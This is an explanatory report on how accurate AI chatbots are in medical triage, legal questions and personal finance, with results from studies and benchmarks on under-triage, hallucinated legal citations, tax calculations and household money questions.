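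The team then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. This produced 16 variants of each vignette and 960 replies in total. Each reply had to name one of four levels of care, and half of the vignettes had a single correct level.

| Right level of care | Vignettes | Replies | Correct | Too urgent or not urgent enough |
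|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8%, all too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6%, all not urgent enough |

About 66% of these replies were correct, with the highest error rates at the two ends of the triage scale. Most of the over-triage was mild, and none of the patients who should have stayed at home were told to go to an emergency department. In the other half of the vignettes, where the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels, 96.0% of the replies were acceptable.

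The 51.6% under-triage rate that made the headlines comes from four emergency vignettes covering only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 replies (88%) and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 (16%). In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, it under-triaged none of 128 replies. Including those replies in the main result would have lowered the rate to 17% (33 of 192). Neither 51.6% nor 17% is an estimate of how often the tool misses an emergency in real life, because the scenarios were not a random sample of the emergencies people bring to it.

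The study's other results are more useful for judging how dependable the tool is. Accuracy on the clear cases was 77.9% with test results and 54.6% without them. For a mild sore throat, all 16 replies correctly advised staying at home when the vignette included a negative strep test, but 13 of 16 were too cautious when it did not. Few people have a strep test at home. In the borderline cases, the share of replies that changed the level of care rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when a comment from a friend or relative was included, though nearly all of these replies stayed within the acceptable range. A banner with the number of a suicide crisis line appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and adding normal test results to one of these vignettes made the banner disappear.

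OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower objected to the design, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that it "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The prompt did differ from ordinary use, since it requested a single level of care and instructed the chatbot not to ask clarifying questions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, checked how much the format mattered. They gave the 60 vignettes, without the variations in race and so on, to six models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompt the models chose an acceptable level 81.8% of the time, close to ChatGPT Health's 80.0% on the same versions. On the four emergency vignettes, the under-triage rate depended heavily on how the researchers asked:

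| Format | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, ending in a letter from A to D | 17% |
| Original wording, answered in free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it, answered in free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it, answered with one letter | 21% |

The language models judging the replies scored every "miss" in the 50% figure as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But most of these misses came from the two symptom-only cases, where the replies told the patient to be seen that day. For ketoacidosis, they told the patient to go to the emergency department if a glucose or ketone reading was high or the patient couldn't take one. Requiring a model to choose a lettered answer can also hide good advice. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free-text replies but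 in none of the 25 where it had to choose a letter.

There is also disagreement about the right answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no experienced clinician would delay treating the patients whom ChatGPT Health under-triaged. The doctor who audited replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the asthma patient had to go straight to the emergency department. One auditor's opinion does not outweigh that of three doctors working from published guidelines, but the dispute matters because the asthma case accounts for most of the headline figure.

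Fraile Navarro and colleagues regard the conditional advice as a reasonable way to start a conversation, and it probably is. But it works only if the patient takes the reading, understands it and goes back to the instruction. *CARE-Bench* describes replies that contain relevant medical content but don't make it easy for a lay reader to find what to do now. A marker who reads the whole reply carefully may credit advice that a frightened person would miss.

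Newer models still understate the urgency of some high-risk cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of them on breathing problems, with 150 replies from each. ChatGPT-5.5 gave the right level of urgency in 77.3% of replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70.7% and Grok 4.1 in 63.3%. Each model gave 50 of its replies to high-risk cases, and ChatGPT understated the urgency in 8% of these, Gemini in 16% and Grok in 22%.

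A chatbot's stated confidence does little to help users spot errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots rated as less urgent than they were.

### What happened when the public asked the questions

In all of these triage tests, researchers wrote the questions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had members of the public write them instead. The 1,298 participants, all in Britain, read scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out or a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. They had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly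 assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine. The researchers also gave the same ten scenarios directly to the models.

The first two rows below come from the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026), and the last from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

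| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | About 43% |

People with a chatbot were worse at naming the condition than people without one, and no better at deciding what to do.

People using the models named the condition correctly about 60 percentage points less often than the models did alone. The gap was only about 12 points for choosing an action, but the models alone chose correctly just 56.3% of the time. Even if people had passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly, they would have chosen the wrong action more than four times in ten. Better communication would have helped a great deal with diagnosis, but much less with choosing an action, which matters most for safety.

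About half of the mistakes seemed to come from participants who left out important details, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story. The researchers read only 30 of the conversations closely, so the proportion is rough. One participant reported severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but not where they were, how bad they were or how often they came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. The participant's written scenario described gallstones and included the missing details, but the participant evidently didn't know that they mattered.

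Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and a dislike of light. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o advised going to an emergency room. The other called it "terrible" without saying how it began, and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and advised rest in a dark room. The difference was not arbitrary, because a sudden start is an important warning sign, but a doctor who heard the second account would have asked how the headache started.

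The chatbots often named the right condition at some point in the conversation, but by the end the person no longer considered it a real possibility, as Blackburn (2025) reported in *Bot-ched advice*, based on an early version of the paper. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that replies often mixed good and bad information, which users struggled to tell apart. This difficulty led people to reject correct answers. Greater trust in the chatbots would have led people to keep more of the correct diagnoses, but also more of the wrong ones.

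The participants were acting out someone else's illness. A person with real stomach pain knows where it hurts without looking it up and has more reason to read the answer carefully, but does not start with a doctor's written summary of the relevant facts. It is hard to say which difference has the larger effect, so the size of the gap in daily life is uncertain.

### Newer models and real users

All three models were state of the art when the researchers ran the experiment in late 2024, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. OpenAI has since retired the one it supplied. The company told the New York Times that its current models are much better on health and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. More medical knowledge could hardly have improved how well the models named conditions, since they already scored 94.9% when given all the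 details. Asking questions might help a lot, because many of the failures began with a missing detail that nobody asked for.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with lay users and 2026 models. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* tested whether newer models asked key questions before giving advice, but it used scripted and simulated patients. Bean and colleagues had also tried simulated patients, and the chatbots did far better with them than with real people.

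*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence from real users. In this randomised Google study, 802 American adults preparing for medical appointments held 866 conversations with a chatbot. Some used a version that followed a set procedure of gathering the person's history, explaining what to expect and drawing up questions for the doctor. Others used the same underlying model with few instructions. Medical safety was high in every group, and the set procedure brought greater benefit. The study did not measure whether people ended up with the right idea of what was wrong with them.

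The study found no significant correlation between clinicians' and participants' ratings of the chatbots. Barr takes this to mean that the two ratings capture different qualities. That may explain some of the difference, since a patient can judge whether a reply was easy to follow and a doctor can judge whether it was sound. The finding still suggests that people's satisfaction with a medical chatbot is a poor guide to its quality.

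### AI in clinics

The most favourable results come from settings where AI advises a professional rather than the patient. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) evaluated AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check clinicians' notes during visits and flag possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 primary care clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. These are relative reductions, so most of the errors remained.

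AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, one of the models that had failed to help the British public. After examining the patient, a trained clinician in Nairobi wrote down the relevant findings and judged whether each warning made sense, the two tasks at which lay users had failed. However, clinicians can also follow bad AI advice.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, is a much larger randomised test but provides less evidence about chatbots, because its AI reads X-ray images. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI was used to decide whether each scan needed one radiologist or two, and to help radiologists detect cancers.

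The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings that the earlier screening may have missed. HealthDay (2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which is the 12% reduction that ecancer reported. That is about 82 women compared with 93, a difference of 11 among more than 100,000, which could easily be due to chance. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was no worse than screening without AI, which is what it was designed to test.

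Other results favour the AI more clearly. Screening with it caught a larger share of cancers than standard reading, which caught 73.8%. It did so without causing more false alarms, as epocrates reports that 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups. Radiologists also had fewer scans to read. Together, these results are stronger evidence of benefit to patients than there is yet for any chatbot.

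### Accuracy by task and date

The table first shows how accurate models were when a researcher gave them the whole question, and then how accurate members of the public were when they used those models.

| Task | Models and date | Model alone | With the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying to health conversations (share of points) | GPT-5.6 models, June 2026 | 56–57 | Not measured |
| Clinical cases for professionals (share of points) | Four systems, May 2026 | 44–59 | Not applicable |
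| Naming a relevant condition | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, late 2024 | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Choosing the right action | The same three models, late 2024 | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |
| Triage with one right level | ChatGPT Health, January 2026 | 66% | Not measured |
| Triage, with two levels accepted in some cases | Six models, 2026 | 79–84% | Not measured |
| Triage of breathing problems, exact level | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1, 2026 | 63–77% | Not measured |

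The 2026 triage scores range from 63% to 84%, partly because some studies marked answers more strictly than others. All are higher than the 56.3% recorded in late 2024, but the cases were different, so the scores cannot show how much the models have improved. The only direct measurements of how well members of the public do with chatbots still come from 2024 models. Current chatbots ask questions much more often, so people probably get better results with them, but nobody has measured how much better.

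## How accurate AI is on legal questions

The correct answer to a legal question depends on the date and on where the person asking lives, far more than the answer to a medical question does. Neighbouring states can give tenants different rights, and a single judgment can overturn a rule that has stood for decades. Legal work also involves several kinds of task. A chatbot might correctly explain what a security deposit is but invent a case when asked for a supporting one, or find a suitable case but misapply it to the user's lease. Reviewing a contract differs from these tasks because the model is given the text. Advising a lay person can require all of these skills, as well as finding out facts that the person did not think to mention.

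Early tests concentrated on cases and citations, since judges had begun to catch lawyers filing briefs that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

### Citations in 2024

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked four models about randomly selected cases from the US federal courts. The questions ranged from simple ones, such as whether a case existed, to what the court had decided or how one case affected another as a precedent. The researchers counted any answer that contradicted the facts as a hallucination, whether it invented a case or misstated a real one. ChatGPT 4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2, the worst of the four, 88%.

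The models relied on their training data, and few people have written about a typical federal case. They did better on newer and better-known cases. The 58% is therefore a poor guide to how often ChatGPT 4 misled people who asked ordinary legal questions, and all four models are now long out of date. The study also found that the models often failed to correct false assumptions in questions, which is a particular risk for people without lawyers. For example, a tenant who asks how many days they have to leave after a spoken eviction notice assumes that a spoken notice is valid.

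Companies that sell research tools to lawyers said they had dealt with the problem. Their tools search a legal database for relevant documents, then give those documents to a language model to write the answer. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Between March and May 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these tools on 202 questions they had registered publicly beforehand (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024).

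They defined a hallucination as an answer that contains any false information or cites a source for a claim the source does not support. An accurate answer had to be correct and properly sourced. Refusals and correct answers without sources counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
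| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | nearly half |

The last column, calculated from the other three, matters most to someone who has just received an answer. Ask Practical Law AI looks about as safe as Lexis+ AI across all questions, but less safe across only the questions it fully answered. It searched only articles by its owner's in-house lawyers, so it often had no material to base an answer on.

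All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database. An answer failed if it contained a single false statement, which put Westlaw's tool at a disadvantage because its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. The tools were most accurate on questions that contained a false assumption and still hallucinated on ordinary questions from bar exam courses, so trick questions do not explain the results.

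### How an answer can cite a real case and still be wrong

LexisNexis's promise was true in a narrow sense, since its links led to real documents. But a real case supports an answer only if it is relevant, matches the answer's claim, is still good law and applies where the user lives. Magesh and colleagues found failures on each of these points.

When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by a different judge. The search had probably matched the word "judge" and the name "Luther", because the plaintiff was called William Luther.

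An AI tool can cite a relevant case that doesn't support its claim. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had held. Judgments set out the facts, each side's arguments and often a lower court's ruling before the decision, so a sentence taken from the wrong part can look like a statement of the law. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on sleeping on state land and cited a case in which the court had struck the ban down.

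Legal AI tools can also apply law that has been overruled. When asked about abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited a different case that describes *Casey* and that no court has overturned. LexisNexis's own citation checker marked that case with a positive symbol, so a user who checked whether it was still valid would have found nothing wrong.

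Finally, the case has to come from a court whose rulings apply. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do on a question of federal law. Magesh and colleagues also counted sources from the wrong jurisdiction as hallucinations. An accurate account of California's rules on deposits, citing a real California case, is still a wrong answer for a tenant in Texas.

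An invented case is comparatively easy to expose, because a search for it finds nothing. But a search will find a real case that the AI has misused, which could make a lay person more confident in the wrong answer. To catch the error, they would have to read the judgment, work out which passage contains the decision, look for later cases that changed it, and know which courts' decisions bind their own court. Even a lawyer can have trouble, since Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case.

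Newer models still make these mistakes, though the recent evidence is weaker. HAQQ, a vendor with an interest in the result, tested ten models on 300 legal prompts in June 2026 and reported that 24% of the answers misstated the law they cited or applied. Another AI model graded the answers, so the figure is only a rough indication.

### Comparisons with lawyers

A high AI error rate matters less if lawyers make as many errors. The Vals Legal AI Reports, from a company that tests AI systems, compare AI products with lawyers working without AI. The first, in February 2025, mostly covered work on documents. LawSites' *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025) lists tasks including extracting information, summarising, and "redlining" (marking changes on a draft contract). Software compared anonymised responses with reference answers, according to Artificial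 Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

The best performer, Harvey Assistant, scored 94.8% on questions about documents. Xira reported that Harvey Assistant beat the lawyers on four of the six tasks it attempted and matched them on a fifth.

The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, tested legal research on 200 questions about US law, with answers collected in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers blind. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, while the lawyers who answered the questions scored 69%. The three specialist legal products averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher on sources.

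The AI products outscored the lawyers on three-quarters of the questions, but the lawyers received fewer zeros. Part of the AI products' lead may be due to the lawyers' shorter answers, which sometimes left out points on the marking sheet. On questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction, scores fell by 14 points on average. However, there were only 14 such questions, and ChatGPT's score did not fall on them.

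The 80% score does not measure how much AI had improved since Magesh and colleagues' tests, because Vals gave partial credit for flawed answers and tested different products. Companies also chose whether to take part and could withdraw before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from most of the first report after seeing it written, and the market leaders were absent from the second, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out. Companies that expect a poor result have a reason to stay away, so the published scores probably overstate the accuracy of legal AI products as a group. This is less of a concern for ChatGPT's score, because ChatGPT was the only general chatbot in the test and many more people use it.

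By 2026, AI could explain settled law better than many experts. In a Stanford study, 16 law professors wrote answers to 40 questions on contract law, then compared answers without knowing which came from a colleague or an AI. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). They also flagged the AI's answers as misleading or harmful far less often than their colleagues' (Scottish Legal News, *Invitation to cheat*). Professors can recognise a wrong answer about contract law, so their preference is good evidence of quality. But contract law is one of the easier subjects for a language model, because textbooks cover the basics thoroughly and the rules change slowly.

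Complete pieces of legal work were much harder for AI. Harvey, the company behind Harvey Assistant, built a test of more than 1,200 law-firm tasks. *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reported that leading models completed fewer than 10% of them in May 2026. To pass a task, a model had to meet all of its roughly 60 criteria. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would pass only about 5% of tasks. At the reported pass rate, a lawyer would still have had to correct nearly every piece of work, though the corrections might have been small.

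### Applying the law to one person's situation

An AI model's accuracy on legal questions can vary considerably by task. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.5% on Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard, which uses legal reasoning tasks that mostly supply the text to be analysed, such as a contract clause. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* has 262 questions about US immigration law, which experts wrote from the point of view of people such as migrants and employers. The same model scored only 75.4% on it, although this was the highest score among 25 models.

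The 75.4% is the average share of marking points that the model's answers met. It met every point on just 26.3% of the questions. Many of the other answers may have been useful but incomplete rather than misleading. Still, an immigrant who doesn't hear about one deadline or exception can lose a case. On questions from people with temporary protection from deportation, the best model met 63.9% of the points.

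Every model was better at explaining general rules than at applying them to the situation of the person asking. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern in Vietnamese law. Models asked to explain 60 legal articles to a lay reader, with a practical example for each, had more trouble with the examples than with the explanations.

Recent changes in the law caused the largest drop in accuracy in the immigration test. Models met 64.0% of the points about established law but 7.3% of those about rules from 2025 and 2026. Web search helped, but the best model using it still met only 43.1% of the points about recent rules. Users can't easily notice these errors, because an answer based on an outdated rule looks the same as one based on the current rule.

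People also leave out facts that matter. Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, gives the example of someone who asks what penalty they face for speeding in Singapore. The answer depends on their vehicle, speed and existing demerit points. The benchmark, SG-LegalClarify, tested 19 models in 1,860 scenarios covering employment, property, family law and other fields. Often, the model could get such facts only by asking a simulated user for them. Without web search, models asked no clarifying question in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts.

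Even when models with web search asked about every missing fact, they reached the right conclusion in only 55.6% of trials and a wrong one in 32.1%. In the rest they reached no conclusion. The models also often lacked the legal rule, meeting only 56.5% of the marking points for identifying the correct law even with web search. The best model met 77.8% of all the required points with web search and 69.8% without it.

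### Tests of everyday problems

When pollsters ask about "legal matters", most people probably think of a landlord, an employer or a divorce, not of research into federal precedents. Few tests have used such problems. In November 2026, Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures published one that comes close. They tested 23 AI systems on civil legal problems in six US states, using 252 scenarios developed with legal-aid experts. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and the systems could search the web and ask questions.

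None of the 23 AI systems tested reached the 80% of marking points that Vals had set as the standard for a dependable first contact, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*. Qwen 3.8 Max came first with 76.4%. The systems met 78% to 87% of the points for explaining legal concepts, but only 30% to 50% when they had to name a specific service, such as a local legal-aid group. Most often they gave a national directory instead, which leaves the person to work out which service covers their area.

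The *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) tests AI models on twelve kinds of employment law task. The best general models averaged 0.61 out of 1, and a model built for employment law averaged 0.68. The specialist model got every single-choice question right, but scored 0.11 on a task that measured how closely its wording matched a reference text. Because the average combines such different scores, it is a poor guide to how often an employee would get good advice.

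PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* tests how accurately models calculate taxes and benefits for 100 US households. In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol matched the reference figures exactly 95.0% of the time. But the model was given a description of each household, while a claimant who asks why their payments have stopped may not know which facts matter, and may also need advice on an appeal.

Consumer law has been tested even less, although the British consumer group Which? has included it in a wider test of chatbots. Nearly all the large tests cover other countries' law, so there is little accuracy data to compare with the 69% of British respondents who said they trust chatbots on legal matters.

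The tests of advice also relied on written questions or simulated users. In the Oxford medical experiment, chatbots did much better with simulated patients than with real people, and there is no obvious reason law would be different. A legal version of the experiment would give people a scenario about a dispute with a landlord, let some of them use a chatbot, and check whether they understood their rights and took the right next step.

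The comparison group in such an experiment should not have a lawyer, because most people with these problems don't have adequate legal help. EconoTimes cites a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States. It found that low-income Americans got no help or not enough for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. For many of them, a chatbot that meets three-quarters of an expert's criteria may be better than nothing, unless it gets the deadline for replying to the court wrong.

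## How accurate AI is on financial questions

Financial questions can call for an explanation, a calculation, a current rule or personal advice, and a chatbot can be good at one and bad at another. Someone with a student loan, for example, might ask what compound interest is, how much interest they will pay, what this year's repayment threshold is, or whether to pay the loan off early. A marker can check answers to the first three against an answer key, but not the advice, because two competent advisers can reasonably make different recommendations to the same client.

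Even old models were good at explaining financial terms. *Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could define terms such as "annuity" and "arbitrage" in simple language. FCA staff rated the definitions from 1 to 5 on accuracy, misinformation, jargon and choice of example, and more than 90% scored 4 or 5 on all four criteria. The best AI versions suited readers aged 9 or 10, compared with 14 to 16 for the human-written definitions. A few of the simpler versions were inaccurate or close to misinformation.

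### Analysts' work

Tests of professional work mostly measure how well a model finds figures and calculates with them. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* uses questions that a second- or third-year investment banking analyst should be able to answer from company filings. One asks for the difference between how long Home Depot and Lowe's hold their inventory. Models can search the web and the filings, use a calculator and take up to two hours. Three language models mark each answer against a list of points. An answer that misses an essential point scores zero, and one that misses a lesser point loses part of the credit.

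At the end of October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score, 65.40%. Under stricter marking, which gives credit only if every point is right, the highest score was 55.79%. The best score was 84.8% for analysing company earnings but 34.5% for building a financial model.

Progress has been faster than the headline scores suggest, because the test has become harder. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, 2025) describes the original test, which had 537 questions written by experts. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 48.3% on it. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* with 64.37%. Gemini's score five months later was almost the same, but it was on version 2, which has harder questions and allows less rounding. Claude Opus 4.7 scores only 51.51% on version 2, so the best score on that version rose by about 14 points.

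Analysts may still write better complete reports than AI. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a vendor's guide for buyers, cites a test in which professionals' reports averaged 2.84 on a four-point quality scale and AI reports averaged 2.31.

### Tax returns

Preparing a tax return requires both calculation and knowledge of current rules. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), the tax software company Column Tax gave models all the information they needed to complete 51 returns. The best models got fewer than a third of the federal returns right. They used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic mistakes and misjudged eligibility.

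Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested newer models on returns for the 2025 tax year. They also had the models turn the official forms and instructions into a computer program, which then calculated the returns. The table shows the share of returns with every line correct.

| Model | Model alone | With web search | Program, first attempt | Program, after debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
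| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | Not reported | 62.5% | 95% |

GPT-6 working alone got 83.2% of lines right but only 38% of tax returns, because a return fails if a single line is wrong. Lines depend on one another in chains of up to 30 steps, so a mistake in someone's income can carry through to their deductions, tax and refund. GPT-6 Sol scored much higher on PolicyBench's tax and benefit calculations, perhaps partly because that test marks each figure separately.

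The same model can therefore be unreliable or nearly perfect at tax, depending on how it does the work. The researchers ran the programs on sample returns with known answers and had the models fix the errors. Someone who types their salary into a chatbot has no such samples. Ordinary tax software is closer to the last column, since its makers have written the rules into a program and tested it.

Answer keys can be wrong too. When Han and colleagues compared 50 of Claude Opus 5.5's calculations with those of a human-written reference program, they found seven discrepancies. Six were the model's errors. The seventh was an error in the reference program, which used $400,000 for some widowed taxpayers where the official instructions specify $200,000.

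### Household questions

*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reported in September on the largest recent test of household financial questions. Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advisers, put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each. The questions covered debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions, inheritance tax and retirement. Across the 17 models still in use, 43% of answers passed. The pass rate was 54% on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 12% on the hardest, which involved several interacting tax rules.

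An answer passed only if it included every figure, rule, warning and deadline on Saturn's list, so many of the 57% that failed were incomplete rather than false. Answers that left out a required figure, limit or deadline made up 18.4% of failures, and answers that were incomplete in some other way made up 37.1%. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures (about 3.5% of all answers) and outdated guidance for 2.3% (about 1.3% of all answers). These rates are much less alarming than the overall failure rate, although leaving out a deadline can harm someone as much as getting it wrong.

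The strict standard probably also explains much of the gap between Saturn's 54% pass rate on easy questions and the 90% of definitions that satisfied FCA staff. Saturn's customers compete with chatbots for clients, so the company has some interest in a low score. Its comparisons between models are more useful, because it applied the same standard to every model. Paid models passed 51% of the time and free ones 37%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time overall and 33% on hard questions. The best free model, ChatGPT-5.6 Luna, passed 44% of the time.

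In 2026 the consumer group Which? tested the free versions of five AI tools on 15 common questions about money. Its specialists marked the answers for accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility. The average mark for accuracy, which is not the share of answers that were correct, ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini.

Google objected that the 15 questions were not a representative sample. Fifteen questions are too few to show how often a tool gives wrong answers, or to reliably rank tools whose scores differ by only a few points. But Josh Wilson, who ran the test, said in *Can AI replace financial advice?* that bad answers could do enormous harm even if only one user in 10 or 20 received them.

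The tools did best on general questions with stable answers, such as how equity release works, and had more trouble with questions about current products. When asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that did not exist and Copilot quoted inaccurate rates. OpenAI said its own tests, with web search turned on, gave different results.

Chatbots could also answer wrongly when a question left out a detail. When Which? asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back over the previous 60 to 180 days, as some American insurers do. British insurers generally ask about conditions from at least the past two to five years. A British traveller who had heart trouble a year ago and relied on the chatbots' answer could fail to declare it and later have a claim refused.

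### How an outdated figure changes the answer

When Which? asked how to calculate capital gains tax, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave rates that had been out of date since October 2024. For people in the higher tax bands, the rate on shares rose from 20% to 24% that month. Someone in those bands who used the old rate on a £10,000 taxable gain from shares would set aside £2,000 for a bill of £2,400, even if the AI's method and arithmetic were correct.

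An outdated threshold can also reverse a decision. American taxpayers can take a standard deduction or list their actual deductions, including state and local taxes up to a cap. For 2025, Congress raised the cap from $10,000 to $40,000 for most households. The cap falls by 30 cents for each dollar of income above $500,000, but never below $10,000.

Suppose a married couple had an income of $200,000 in 2025 and paid $25,000 in state and local taxes and $12,000 in mortgage interest. They want to know whether to itemize their deductions or take the standard deduction of $31,500.

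| | Old cap | 2025 cap |
|---|---|---|
| State and local taxes they can deduct | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Mortgage interest | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Total | $22,000 | $37,000 |
| Better choice | Standard deduction | List the deductions |

A chatbot using the old cap would recommend the standard deduction, and the couple would deduct $5,500 too little. At their 22% tax rate, that would cost them $1,210. They would have little reason to suspect a mistake, because the advice was right for the previous year.

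### Advice that suits the person

Financial regulators judge human advisers partly on whether they find out about a client's finances, goals and ability to bear losses before recommending an investment. The consumer group Which? tested a small part of this by asking AI tools how much a user could borrow for a mortgage. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked about both salary and deposit, while Gemini and Google's AI Overviews at first asked only about salary.

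An AI adviser that asks about people's preferences can still misunderstand their answers. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) found that when this happened, the adviser had little effect on people's choices or even steered them towards unsuitable investments. Participants trusted an extroverted version of the adviser more and were more satisfied with it, although its advice was worse.

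Another approach is to compare chatbots with professionals. *We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did* (Taylor, 2026), in the magazine Kiplinger, compared them with certified financial planners and found that the chatbots often gave sound guidance but frequently didn't deal well with people's circumstances and emotions. That summary comes from the board that certifies the planners, which is not a neutral source. Professionals are also an imperfect standard, since some give poor advice or have conflicts of interest.

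In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's financial advice throughout their lives. They first had 1,000 American adults describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing. The simulated people then went through random changes in pay, jobs and investment returns from year to year. At each age, the simulation took a request from someone of similar age, income and employment status, filled in the simulated person's own figures and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model converted the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest, which the simulation applied before moving on to the next year.

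By the standards of economic theory, the advice would improve on what most respondents were doing. Nearly all the simulated people who followed it had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. They held mostly diversified share funds rather than individual shares or cryptocurrency, and moved out of shares gradually after 45. But they also spent too little in retirement and cut back sharply after losing a job, even when they had savings. Results were similar for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

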